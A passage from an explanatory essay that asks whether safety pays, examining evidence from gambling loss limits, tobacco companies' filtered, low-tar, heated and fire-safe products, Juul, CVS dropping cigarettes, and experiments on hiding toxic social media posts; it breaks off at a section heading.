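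The industry's evidence is no more independent. PRZen's *Finland's €1.3 Billion Digital Gambling Market Faces Regulatory Tug-of-War* (2026), a press release, puts the offshore share at roughly half of all online bets and reports industry warnings that new limits would make things worse. Counting bets probably exaggerates the share of money lost offshore if people use these sites mainly for casino games, where players stake the same money repeatedly. More importantly, market share is not evidence of why people left, which may have been for better odds, larger bonuses or games the monopoly did not offer.

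There is little good evidence on the most important question, which is how many people move to another site when they reach a limit. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* pointed out in 2016 that nobody had established how often this happened. One person interviewed by Newall and colleagues doubted that switching was common, because customers who threatened to leave for unlicensed operators kept coming back. But an operator sees only its own accounts, and a customer who comes back may also be gambling elsewhere.

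The warning is also hard to reconcile with the claim that safety pays. If customers will seek out an illegal site to escape a limit, they can much more easily open an account with a licensed competitor. A company that sets a strict limit alone should then expect to lose its heaviest gamblers. The industry could reply that mild limits build loyalty and only strict ones drive customers away. That may be true, but mild limits also seem to do the least for people with gambling problems.

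Suppose a customer loses £1,500 a month with one company, which then introduces a monthly limit of £500. If the customer takes the other £1,000 to a competitor, the first company loses two-thirds of its income from that person, and the customer loses as much as before. The competitor may even make things worse, because it sees only a new customer losing £1,000 a month and might offer that person a bonus. One interviewee said that a gambler whom one company treats as high-risk can still get plenty of advertising from another that hasn't noticed a problem.

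A limit that covers all licensed companies would remove most of this problem, though customers could still use unlicensed sites. Finland plans to open its online market to competition in July 2027, and a government advisory group has proposed a register that would apply loss limits across operators. Paf, the operator that has gone furthest in limiting losses on its own, will probably compete there. It had already asked the Finnish government for a market-wide approach to losses when it lowered its own cap to €16,000, according to Gaming Intelligence.

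## Did tobacco companies gain by selling less harmful products?

A betting company that limits a heavy gambler's losses gives up income, because it has nothing safer to sell that person instead. Cigarette companies, by contrast, could try to make a less harmful cigarette, which might let them keep earning money from smokers while shortening their lives less. They have developed several products of this kind since the early 1950s, but only some went on sale.

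### The race to sell filters

For decades before 1950, three American cigarette brands, Camel, Lucky Strike and Chesterfield, held more than 80% of the market. Then researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. Manufacturers reacted well before the government did, according to John Calfee's *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986). Calfee was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising.

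P. Lorillard, a small company with 6% of the market, launched Kent cigarettes in 1952. Their filter removed much of the nicotine and tar, the sticky residue in smoke that contains many of its cancer-causing chemicals. Liggett & Myers launched a filter brand in 1953, and the other four large manufacturers followed in 1954. Lorillard advertised Kent as offering "the greatest health protection in cigarette history", and Philip Morris said its brand "takes the fear out of smoking".

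Smokers quickly took up filter brands, which rose from 1% or 2% of sales in 1950 to more than 10% by the end of 1954. The five leading unfiltered brands fell from over 90% of the market to 50% between 1950 and 1955. Brown & Williamson, one of the smallest manufacturers, was the only one to concentrate on filters and the only one whose sales grew in 1954.

But the advertisements also reminded people that cigarettes might kill them. Sales per person fell 3% in 1953 and another 6% in 1954, the worst decline in the half-century that Calfee examined. The news about cancer must have caused some of the decline, but the trade press at the time also blamed the advertising.

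Calfee's explanation is that a small company could gain from advertising that hurt the industry. Suppose a frightening campaign shrinks the whole market by 6%. Leaving aside the cost of the campaign, a company with 6% of the market breaks even if its share rises to 6.4%, while a company with 30% needs almost 32%. All four smaller manufacturers used fear in their advertising, while the two largest, American Tobacco and R. J. Reynolds, never did.

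Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to the strong version of the claim that safety pays. Small firms offered a product that seemed safer, customers moved to it, and larger rivals copied it within two years without any law requiring them to. But the product was not reliably safer. Kent's first filter contained crocidolite, a form of asbestos. Manufacturers also loosened their filters to improve the taste, which smokers could judge, unlike the amount of tar. In 1955 tests, Kent cigarettes produced six times as much tar as they had in 1952. By 1957 the typical filter cigarette was no better than an unfiltered one.

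Smokers learned how much tar each brand produced from *Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest*, which published measurements in 1957. The companies then began to compete on the published figures, in what became known as the "tar derby". Average tar and nicotine levels, weighted by sales, fell by nearly 40% between mid-1957 and the end of 1959. As with restaurants and cars, competition improved the measured quality only after somebody other than the seller measured it. The competition was also expensive, with advertising spending in the main media rising from over $55 million in 1952 to about $150 million in 1959, according to a review of low-tar cigarettes by the National Cancer Institute (2001).

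### Who stopped the competition?

In January 1954, most of the large manufacturers, but not Liggett & Myers, published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of American newspapers. They said they believed their products did not harm health, promised to treat people's health as their first responsibility, and announced a joint committee to fund research. The statement gave the signatories a common position on cancer, which was hard to reconcile with advertisements that frightened smokers about rival brands.

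In 1992, a federal judge who examined 1,500 confidential industry documents concluded that the research had not been independent and that the companies had never intended to publish all their findings. A higher court vacated the ruling on procedural grounds. The Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight reported the judge's conclusion in *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997).

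The FTC also intervened, circulating advertising guides in late 1954 and formally issuing them in 1955. The guides prohibited references to the throat, lungs or doctors, but allowed companies to advertise taste and pleasure. Peeler's *A Historical Overview* records that they also banned claims about low tar unless "competent scientific proof" supported them. Frightening advertisements disappeared within months, and cigarette sales recovered strongly in 1955. The tar derby became possible two years later because companies could cite the magazines' measurements as proof.

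In December 1959 the FTC's staff began secret talks with the six large manufacturers. They said they would now treat any tar figure as an implied claim about health and require evidence from studies of disease in smokers. No company could supply this, because lung cancer takes many years to develop. Early in 1960 the FTC announced that the companies had "voluntarily" agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels. Duke, a new low-tar brand, changed its slogan from "lowest in tars" to "designed with your taste in mind". When *Reader's Digest* tested leading brands again in 1963, tar levels had barely changed in two years, and the magazine blamed the FTC.

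Calfee argues that the regulator destroyed a useful form of competition. While companies could advertise tar levels, they had a reason to reduce them, and by attacking each other they informed smokers of the dangers more vividly than any official warning did. After the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, sales per person fell by only 3.5% and recovered over the next two years. Calfee thinks the report would have had a larger effect if companies had been free to use it against their rivals.

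A later article, *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (2001), uses industry documents and an analysis of the advertisements to argue that collusion among the companies, not the FTC, ended the fear advertising of the early 1950s. Some of Calfee's own evidence fits this. The press noted in 1955 that the FTC's guides had a doubtful legal basis and relied on the industry's willingness to obey. When the FTC reversed its policy in 1966 and allowed tar claims again, the industry's self-regulation group objected.

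Collusion probably would not have lasted on its own, however, and regulation and collusion seem to have supported each other. The tar derby broke out three years after the Frank Statement, as soon as the companies had figures they could use. In 1966 two of the smaller manufacturers left the industry group and went back to advertising tar. The large companies wanted a truce but the small ones had a reason to break it, so the large companies benefited from FTC rules that bound everyone.

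### Did smokers benefit from less tar?

Calfee's argument also depends on lower tar figures meaning less illness. The companies measured tar with machines that took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals. People smoke for nicotine, and when a cigarette supplies less of it, many take deeper or more frequent puffs, or smoke more cigarettes. Later low-tar brands had tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air, and smokers could cover these with their lips or fingers without noticing. Researchers call these behaviours compensation.

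How much a low-tar cigarette reduces a smoker's tar intake depends partly on its ratio of tar to nicotine. Suppose a regular cigarette gives 20 mg of tar and 1.2 mg of nicotine when tested on a smoking machine, and a low-tar one gives 10 mg and 0.6 mg. A smoker who draws harder on the low-tar cigarette to get their usual 1.2 mg of nicotine also inhales the usual 20 mg of tar. If the low-tar cigarette instead gives 10 mg of tar and 0.8 mg of nicotine, the same smoker inhales 15 mg of tar, which is a quarter less than from the regular cigarette, although the amount on the label is half as much.

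Smokers usually compensate only partly for the lower nicotine in light cigarettes. Reason's *More Co-Conspirators in the Light Cigarette 'Fraud'*, an opinion piece sympathetic to Calfee, says they generally take in more nicotine than the official rating suggests, but less than they would from regular cigarettes. It accepts that the effect on health is unclear. Calfee is more confident and says later studies found that lung cancer deaths fell roughly in line with tar.

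Selection can bias such studies, because people who choose a low-tar brand may also smoke less or look after themselves better. The National Cancer Institute's experts concluded in 2001 that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no clear benefit to public health. In 2014 the Surgeon General found that design changes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer. The later reviews drew on much more evidence than Calfee did, and their conclusion is more convincing.

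Low-tar cigarettes may even have done harm by reassuring people. Older smokers worried about their health took up filters more readily than young people just starting to smoke, and some of these older smokers might otherwise have quit. A company could therefore profit from an apparently safer product partly by keeping customers who would have left, as one would expect from Hanson and Kysar's argument about reassuring safety measures.

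The 1950s are good evidence that demand for safety can transform a market in a few years, but weak evidence that this demand protects people, because the companies competed over a number that was a poor guide to what smokers inhaled.

### The palladium cigarette

Liggett & Myers may have come closer to a cigarette that really was less dangerous. In 1954 it hired the research firm Arthur D. Little to help find out which part of cigarette smoke caused tumours when scientists painted it on the skin of mice. The main causes were polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of chemicals that form when tobacco burns. Liggett's researchers added several hundred materials to tobacco to find one that would stop these chemicals forming, and the metal palladium worked best.

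Smoke from cigarettes treated with palladium and extra nitrate produced up to 100% fewer cancerous tumours in the mice, and up to 88% fewer non-cancerous ones, than smoke from untreated cigarettes. Liggett designed a filter to remove the additional irritants the nitrate produced. It had spent $13 million on the biological testing by the end of 1978. A confidential memorandum, which the Committee on Government Reform and Oversight attributes to Liggett's lawyers, said "some major health benefits can be predicted".

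Results on mouse skin may not hold for human lungs, and a cigarette that caused fewer tumours might still have caused heart disease and emphysema. But the company's lawyers worried mainly about what would follow if the cigarette did protect people. In October 1977 Joseph Greer, Liggett's general counsel, drafted a memorandum warning that advertising the cigarette could encourage cancer lawsuits and "result in infinite liability".

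Liggett had been telling judges that experiments on mice proved nothing about people. Greer reasoned that if the company now used the same kind of experiment to promote a new cigarette, it would have "obliterated its defense". Greer also thought the launch might reveal that Liggett knew more about cancer than it had admitted, and lead to stronger warnings on its existing brands. The FTC would probably demand proof of any health claim, and supplying it would mean conceding that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous.

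Launching a safer cigarette could add more to a company's expected legal costs than the product earns. Suppose past customers could claim $10 billion from a company, which thinks it has a 1% chance of having to pay. The expected cost is $100 million. If launching a safer cigarette raises that chance to 5%, the expected cost rises to $500 million, and the new brand has to earn more than $400 million to be worth launching. A newcomer with no past customers would not face this cost, so the established company best placed to make a safer cigarette may also have the strongest reason to withhold it.

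Liggett never sold the cigarette, though one of its leading researchers said it was ready for the market in 1979, according to *Pure Smoke* by the law professor Givelber (2005). Givelber also quotes a document by industry lawyers which says that Liggett gave up because it feared litigation and was under pressure from competitors, then used its patent to keep the invention from others.

The evidence of pressure from competitors is weaker than that about lawsuits. Lawrence Meyer, a former lawyer for Liggett, testified for the state of Washington that Greer had told him a Brown & Williamson lawyer warned of consequences if Liggett went ahead. But Greer had died in 1985, and Meyer sometimes seemed unsure about the word "threat", according to a news report reproduced in the Media Awareness Project's *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*. Liggett also had a commercial reason to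 proceed. The Media Awareness Project's *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette* says that the struggling company once saw the project as the salvation of its business.

#### Why lawsuits did not encourage safer cigarettes

Givelber explains why the threat of lawsuits, which people usually expect to make products safer, might have discouraged tobacco companies from making safer ones. Ordinarily, after someone falls on a dark staircase, the landlord has good reason to install a light, because the next person who falls will sue. American courts also generally prevent the first victim from using the new light as proof that the landlord had been careless. This protection has many exceptions, but the fear of future claims normally outweighs the risk of strengthening old ones.

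Cigarette companies expected people to keep smoking despite the danger, and juries to hold smokers responsible for a risk that everyone had heard about. Selling their existing cigarettes therefore carried little legal risk. As long as nobody knew how to make a safer cigarette, a company could also argue that it was not at fault for failing to make one, so successful research would weaken its defense.

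Several companies acted in line with this. Reynolds began animal research in 1965 and closed the laboratory in 1970. One of its scientists later said the company did not want to collect information that might be used against it, though company officials said an industry research council could do the work more efficiently. In 1989 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson rejected a proposal to approach regulators about less toxic cigarettes, arguing that science had not shown that smoking causes disease.

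A Philip Morris scientist suggested in 1961 that the company develop modified cigarettes, and perhaps stockpile the materials, in case of "momentous breaks in cancer research". The proposal was not company policy, but it rested on the assumption that a safer cigarette would become worth selling only once the evidence against ordinary ones was overwhelming.

Givelber blames the law only partly. The companies' lawyers had little to gain from playing down the risk of lawsuits and may have unintentionally overstated it. Companies also had a commercial reason to avoid research into safer cigarettes, because it would cast doubt on their public claim that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful. Givelber reports that companies apparently had a "gentleman's agreement" not to produce a safer cigarette, and that they often broke it.

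### Premier

Reynolds eventually sold Premier, which looked like an ordinary cigarette but had a carbon tip that heated the tobacco without burning it. Most of the dangerous chemicals in smoke come from burning, and Reynolds acknowledged in internal documents that only a product of this type could eliminate the "biological activity" of smoke, the industry's euphemism for its tendency to cause cancer. Reynolds reportedly spent more than $300 million on the project.

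Reynolds began selling Premier in St Louis, Phoenix and Tucson in October 1988 and withdrew it within about five months. Smokers disliked the taste and smell, and many found it hard to light. Reynolds advertised it as cleaner but avoided saying it was safer, because of the same legal concerns that had troubled Liggett. Health organisations, including the American Medical Association, wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate Premier as a drug.

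Premier's failure suggests that smokers would not accept an unpleasant cigarette for the sake of their health. It doesn't show how they would have responded if Reynolds had clearly stated the health benefit, which it never did. Reynolds had also just gone through a huge takeover that left it deep in debt and less willing to persist with an expensive experiment. Still, smokers who could buy their usual brand at the same counter had little reason to keep trying Premier. A company whose safer product is worse to use will struggle to attract customers, even if it has overcome its lawyers' objections.

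### Cigarettes that go out by themselves

A dropped cigarette can smoulder in a sofa long enough to start a fire. Cigarettes and other lit tobacco products caused 31,200 fires in the United States in 2001, killing 830 civilians, according to *"Fire Safer" Cigarettes* (Alpert, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005). Two out of five victims were people in the building other than the smoker, often children or the elderly, so much of the harm fell on third parties.

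Manufacturers can make a cigarette more likely to go out when no one is puffing on it by adding thin bands of less porous paper, which limit the oxygen reaching the burning tip. Companies worked on such designs for decades. Internal documents made public after the industry's 1998 settlement with American states show that they had produced a less fire-prone cigarette years earlier and kept it off the market, while saying publicly that it was not technically feasible or that smokers would not accept it.

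Politicians took a long time to force the change. Joseph Moakley, a congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a bill in 1979 after a cigarette fire in his district killed a couple and their five children. Congress instead ordered a study, which concluded in 1987 that a cigarette less likely to start fires was technically feasible. A 1990 law ordered the development of a test but gave no agency the power to require it. New York passed its own law in 2000 and enforced a standard from 28 June 2004. Under that standard, no more than a quarter of a brand's cigarettes may burn to the end when testers light 40 of them and lay them on filter paper.

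Alpert and colleagues bought five popular brand types in New York, Massachusetts and California. On average, 10% of the New York cigarettes burned their full length, compared with 99.8% in the other two states. One New York brand exceeded the limit, with 30% burning their full length. The industry's objections about cost and demand also looked weak. A retailers' association had suggested that sales would fall by 40%, but they did not change measurably in the first five months, and the same brands cost no more in Albany than in Boston.

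Philip Morris had voluntarily sold one such brand, Merit, across the country before the standard took effect. But it did not convert its other brands until the law required it, even though the change turned out to hardly reduce sales. This counts against the idea that firms will adopt any protective measure that is cheap enough. Avoiding a loss was not a strong enough motive when customers did not reward the change. The companies may also have worried that one safety standard for cigarettes would lead to others.

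#### The effect on fires

Every American state had adopted a similar law by 2011, so researchers could make many before-and-after comparisons. Their results differ. *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014) found that the rate of deaths in home fires was 19% lower after the laws, after adjusting for differences in population. *The impact of state fire safe cigarette policies on fire fatalities* also reports fewer deaths, injuries and fires.

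The 19% figure is implausibly high as an estimate of the laws' effect. Fires started by smoking materials caused about 23% of home fire deaths in 2010, so the laws would have had to prevent roughly five-sixths of those deaths. Fire deaths were also falling for other reasons, including a decline in smoking and the spread of smoke alarms, and Yau and Marshall acknowledge that these may account for some of the difference.

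Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson (2017), in *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?*, tried to separate the effect of the laws from these trends. They used data from 1999 to 2014 to compare states that had adopted the rule with states that had not yet adopted it. The laws had no statistically significant effect on fire deaths overall or on the number of fires caused by cigarettes. Deaths from cigarette fires seemed to fall in some versions of the analysis, but the effect disappeared when the researchers allowed each state its own trend. They also point out that the new cigarettes behaved much like the old ones in several laboratory tests on furniture.

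Their study also has a serious weakness, because fire departments had not recorded a cause for 41% of fires and 54% of fatal ones. Evidence from Australia, which introduced the rule in 2010, lies in between. *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents* (Ghassempour, Tannous and colleagues, 2022) found 8% fewer home fires from smoking materials in New South Wales and no significant change in deaths. There were only 13 such deaths in ten years, so the study could hardly have detected a change.

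The Associated Press' *Fewer Die in First year of New York 'Fire-safe' Cigarette Law* (2005) reports that cigarette fires killed 28 people in New York in 2004, down from 43 in 2000. But deaths had already been falling, the standard covered only the second half of 2004, and shops had up to 180 days to sell old stock. The laws probably prevented some fires, but fewer than the laboratory figures of 10% and 99.8% suggest.

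### Heated tobacco and nicotine pouches

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, has made the most successful attempt to sell something less harmful than cigarettes. Its main reduced-risk products are IQOS, a device that heats tobacco sticks without burning them, and ZYN, a small nicotine pouch that users place under the lip. Both expose users to far fewer toxins than smoking does, but neither is harmless, and nobody yet has decades of data on users' illnesses.

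In the third quarter of 2025, these smoke-free products supplied 41% of the company's revenue and 42% of its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of making the products. Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Reports Strong Q3 Based on Smoke-Free Surge* (2025) adds that their volume rose 16.6% from a year earlier, while cigarette volume fell 3.2%. Because their share of gross profit exceeded their share of revenue, their gross margin (gross profit as a percentage of revenue) must have been slightly higher than that of cigarettes. If the company's overall gross margin was about 68%, as in the first half of 2025, the margin was roughly 69% for smoke-free products and roughly 67% for cigarettes. The percentages are rounded, so the true gap could be larger or close to zero.

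This evidence supports the weak version of the safety-pays claim better than anything in gambling does. A company can earn at least as much from a pound spent on a less harmful nicotine product as from a pound spent on cigarettes. Unlike a betting company that sets loss limits, it can protect customers without making them spend less. The product also keeps customers dependent on nicotine, so they are likely to keep buying it.

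Philip Morris still sells cigarettes. In 2021 it said it wanted more than half its revenue to come from smoke-free products by 2025, but it missed that target. El Plural's *Philip Morris supera los 11.400 millones en ingresos* (2026) reports that the company announced record quarterly revenue of more than $11.4 billion in October 2026, and gives the smoke-free share only as above 40%. The headline of Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing* attributes that quarter's growth to cigarettes.

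Cigarette revenue can rise even as fewer people smoke, because addicted customers keep buying when the price goes up. Philip Morris International's total revenue grew almost 10% in the first half of 2026, to $21.3 billion, and its gross margin rose from 67.6% to 68.3%, according to the accounts it filed in July (Philip Morris International, 2026). The company gains when smokers switch to IQOS, its heated tobacco product, especially if they would otherwise have quit or bought a rival's product. It also gains from those who keep smoking its cigarettes, so it has little financial reason to hurry them into switching.

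#### Taxes and permission to sell

Part of the profit from heated tobacco comes from tax policy, because many countries tax it less than cigarettes on the grounds that it is probably less harmful. Suppose a pack of either costs €6, and the tax is €4.50 on cigarettes and €3 on heated tobacco. The seller keeps €1.50 from a pack of cigarettes and €3 from a pack of heated tobacco. If the government taxed both at €4.50, the seller would keep €1.50 from either, unless customers were willing to pay more for heated tobacco. Japan, one of the most important markets for IQOS, began to close its tax gap in April 2026.

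Japan also shows how much regulation can shape demand. It effectively keeps nicotine vapes off the ordinary market, so heated tobacco faces less competition there than in Britain. Cigarette sales in Japan roughly halved between 2015 and 2022, as IQOS and other heated tobacco products spread. This is encouraging evidence that smokers will switch in large numbers when a substitute is pleasant enough, though some also keep smoking.

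In the United States, companies need the FDA's permission to sell a new nicotine product, and separate permission to say that it reduces exposure to toxins. The FDA allowed that claim for IQOS in 2020. Earlier products failed because customers had to rely on the manufacturer's word, a problem that official approval can solve. But because of this approval, the success of reduced-risk products doesn't clearly show what would happen in an unregulated market. Governments can also make less harmful products more profitable by taxing them less.

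### Juul

Juul, a slim vaping device with enough nicotine to satisfy a smoker, went on sale in the United States in 2015. Its maker had no cigarette sales to protect, so it should have had a clearer motive than established tobacco companies to replace cigarettes. By late 2018, Juul had around three-quarters of the US retail e-cigarette market. That December, Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of the company.

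Juul very likely reduced harm to adult smokers who switched to it completely, and randomised trials have found that nicotine e-cigarettes help people to stop smoking. But Juul attracted teenagers too, many of whom had never smoked. The share of American high-school students who had vaped in the previous month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019, according to the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey. Juul's sweet flavours and discreet design appealed to both smokers and teenagers. Whether a product reduces harm therefore depends on who buys it, and the seller earns money from both groups.

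Juul stopped selling its fruit and mint flavours in late 2019, when it was under intense pressure from regulators and the public. Many young users moved to other companies' disposable vapes, which still came in sweet flavours. Among high-school students who vaped, the share using disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Juul's decision was only part of the cause, because a federal restriction on flavours in early 2020 covered pre-filled cartridges like Juul's but exempted disposables. Still, customers who wanted the riskier product could easily switch to another seller, and a betting company should expect the same if it alone limits its customers' losses.

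Altria lost most of its investment in Juul. In March 2023 it gave up its stake, by then worth about $250 million, in exchange for rights to some of Juul's heated-tobacco technology. The FDA had ordered Juul off the market in 2022, then suspended the order, and in 2025 it authorised the company's tobacco and menthol products. Selling to teenagers proved very costly, mainly because of regulators and lawsuits, but investors had valued Juul at more than $36 billion while its sales to young people were growing.

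### CVS gives up cigarettes

The American pharmacy chain CVS voluntarily stopped selling tobacco in September 2014. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, including the other things smokers bought when they came in for cigarettes. This was 1.6% of its 2013 revenue of $126.8 billion. It expected profit to fall proportionally more, by about 17 cents a share, or roughly 4% of earnings.

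CVS's revenue still rose, to $139.4 billion in 2014 and $153.3 billion in 2015, mostly because of its prescription business and its work managing drug benefits for employers and insurers. Sales of general goods in its shops fell. The growth therefore doesn't show that giving up tobacco paid for itself, but the decision suited a company trying to win health-care contracts. CVS changed its name to CVS Health at the same time and offered clients a pharmacy network in which patients might have to pay more to collect prescriptions from shops that sold tobacco. This gave CVS a way to earn money from its decision, although nobody outside the company can say how much.

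CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes also had some health benefit. A study co-written by CVS's own researchers found that households which had bought cigarettes only at CVS became 38% more likely to stop buying them. Most smokers could buy cigarettes elsewhere, so the overall effect on smoking was much smaller.

CVS could stop selling cigarettes because tobacco was a small part of its business. A company that sells only cigarettes would lose all its revenue by doing the same, and even Philip Morris International would lose more than half. Walgreens, CVS's closest competitor, kept selling cigarettes, so customers had not rewarded CVS enough to force Walgreens to follow.

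## Does harmful content keep people on social media?

Betting and cigarette companies take money directly from the customers they harm. Most social media platforms are free to use and sell advertising, so their revenue depends on engagement, meaning how long users stay, how much they click and how often they return. Hiding abusive posts therefore loses a platform money if those posts keep people scrolling, but should pay for itself if they drive people away.

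Harmful content could plausibly keep people on social media or drive them away, since people who say they dislike hostile posts may still stop to read a quarrel. To find out which it does, researchers have to change what people see. Comparing users who see a lot of abuse with users who see little isn't enough, because the two groups may already differ in ways that affect how long they stay.

### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

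Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, did this without the platforms' help. In July 2022 they recruited 742 users, mostly through advertisements on Twitter (now X), to install a desktop browser extension. The advertisements did not mention toxic content, so people were less likely to join because of their feelings about it.

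For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Then, without notice, it began hiding toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants. The other 351, the control group, still saw everything. A program scored each text from 0 to 1, predicting the share of human raters who would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, although one of the researchers gives the threshold as 0.2 in ProMarket. Hiding a text usually took less than half a second, and the posts below it moved up.

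The extension hid about 7% of posts and comments and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Compared with the control group, these users spent 9.2% less time on Facebook (1.3 minutes a day) and 6.8% less on YouTube. Their time on Twitter did not change measurably, though they opened it less often. Facebook showed them 27% fewer advertisements (2.3 a day) and Twitter about 6% fewer, though the Twitter result was only marginally significant.

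At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand advertisements, Facebook would lose about 1.5 cents a day per user, or $5.60 a year. Across 200 million similar users, the loss would be about $1.1 billion a year. Facebook would have to charge 37% more per advertisement to earn as much from 27% fewer of them.

Seeing less toxicity also led users to write less of it. The toxicity of their own posts and comments, which the extension never hid, fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

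Roughly four-fifths of the lost time went to other sites. The estimates for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube add up to a loss of about 2.3 minutes a day, while users who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If only one platform hid toxic posts, it could therefore lose business to its rivals, as Juul did when it stopped selling sweet flavours.

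These effects are small and fairly uncertain. Under a stricter statistical test, the overall fall in engagement is only marginally significant, though the evidence for a fall on Facebook remains stronger. The experiment also had no group whose extension hid harmless posts at random, so some of the fall could come from disrupting a feed that the platform had tuned to hold attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that an earlier experiment showed Facebook users less from like-minded sources and did not reduce the time they spent there.

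In a May 2026 revision of their paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement. Another experiment is consistent with that conclusion. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people on X spent slightly less time there and gave fewer likes when researchers filtered hostile political posts out of their feeds.

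### Clicking on things people would rather not read

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 4,120 people, to find out why toxic posts hold attention. Participants practised transcribing either a toxic social media post or a milder version of it. For example, one post expressed hatred of Black people, and its milder version expressed hatred of Mondays. Participants could also click to read the comments, which earned them nothing. Toxic posts raised the share who clicked by 6.1 percentage points, or 18% of the average rate, and the post about Black people raised it by 9.4 points.

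The researchers then asked how much people would accept to transcribe 100 similar posts. Those who had seen the hateful post asked for 62 cents more, although this result is not significant without the participants from a pilot study. If people clicked because they enjoyed toxic posts, they should have asked for less. They also found the hateful post less entertaining than its milder version. An insult with a swear word made no difference to the payment people asked for, and they found it more entertaining than a polite version. Clicks are therefore a poor guide to what people want to see, and a platform that ranks posts by clicks may promote some that its users would rather avoid.

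### A cleaner feed may not make its readers happier

A follow-up study makes it harder to assume that readers benefit from a less toxic feed. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit in two waves, during the 2024 American election campaign and in mid-2025. This time, some of the control group had an extension that hid posts at random.

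After six weeks, people whose toxic posts were hidden reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points relative to the control group. The overall effect was similar in both waves, and hiding posts at random had no such effect. The researchers' main explanation is loneliness. They say toxic posts often come from friends or political allies, so hiding them cuts people off from what those around them are arguing about.

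This surprising result needs to be replicated, since the main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. The follow-up also did not measure engagement, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding. But if the surprising result is right, hiding toxic posts mainly protects the people they attack and leaves those who would have read them somewhat worse off. The harm from toxic posts would then be close to third-party harm, which customers have the least reason to pay a firm to prevent.

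### The Bluesky experiment

An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, had a more hopeful result. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which William Brady led with 2,000 American users over eight weeks around the 2024 election. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do, and the second showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the influence of extreme users by ranking the most prolific posters and posts likely to be toxic lower.

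This third feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed did, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady said the supposed trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping people engaged "may be overstated".

But the researchers measured enjoyment by surveying people. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Neither account reports how long people spent on Bluesky or whether they were still using it months later. In the browser experiment, time on Facebook and the number of advertisements fell even though likes and posts hardly changed. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and the Bluesky results don't show that a cleaner feed would earn as much.

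Platforms have good reason to keep engagement-based feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm increased their engagement over seven weeks. The algorithm changes much more than the amount of hostility in the feed, so this doesn't show that toxic posts caused the increase.

### Why people use social media more than they want to

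A platform earns as much from a minute its user later regrets as from one the user enjoyed. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much social media use comes from poor self-control. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

The researchers let a random group set daily time limits that they usually could not override on the spot. Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones strict enough to restrict their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Separately, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, and three to six weeks after the payments ended they were still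 using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Using social media today therefore seems to increase the desire to use it later.

This habit makes the long-run effect of poor self-control larger than 22 minutes, because each unwanted minute leads to more use later. Allcott and colleagues' model predicts that people with no self-control problems would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and on data from volunteers early in the pandemic, before short videos spread across most platforms. The effect also varied widely between people. According to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

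Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks with the limits. This may be more than a platform would lose by offering them. Facebook showed about 0.6 advertisements a minute in the browser experiment, so losing 22 minutes of use a day for three weeks would mean about 280 fewer advertisements, worth roughly $1.90. This rough comparison suggests that a platform could in principle profit by selling effective limits. However, other companies already sell apps that block social media, and phones come with weaker limits, so a platform would find it hard to charge much.

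#### When everyone else is there

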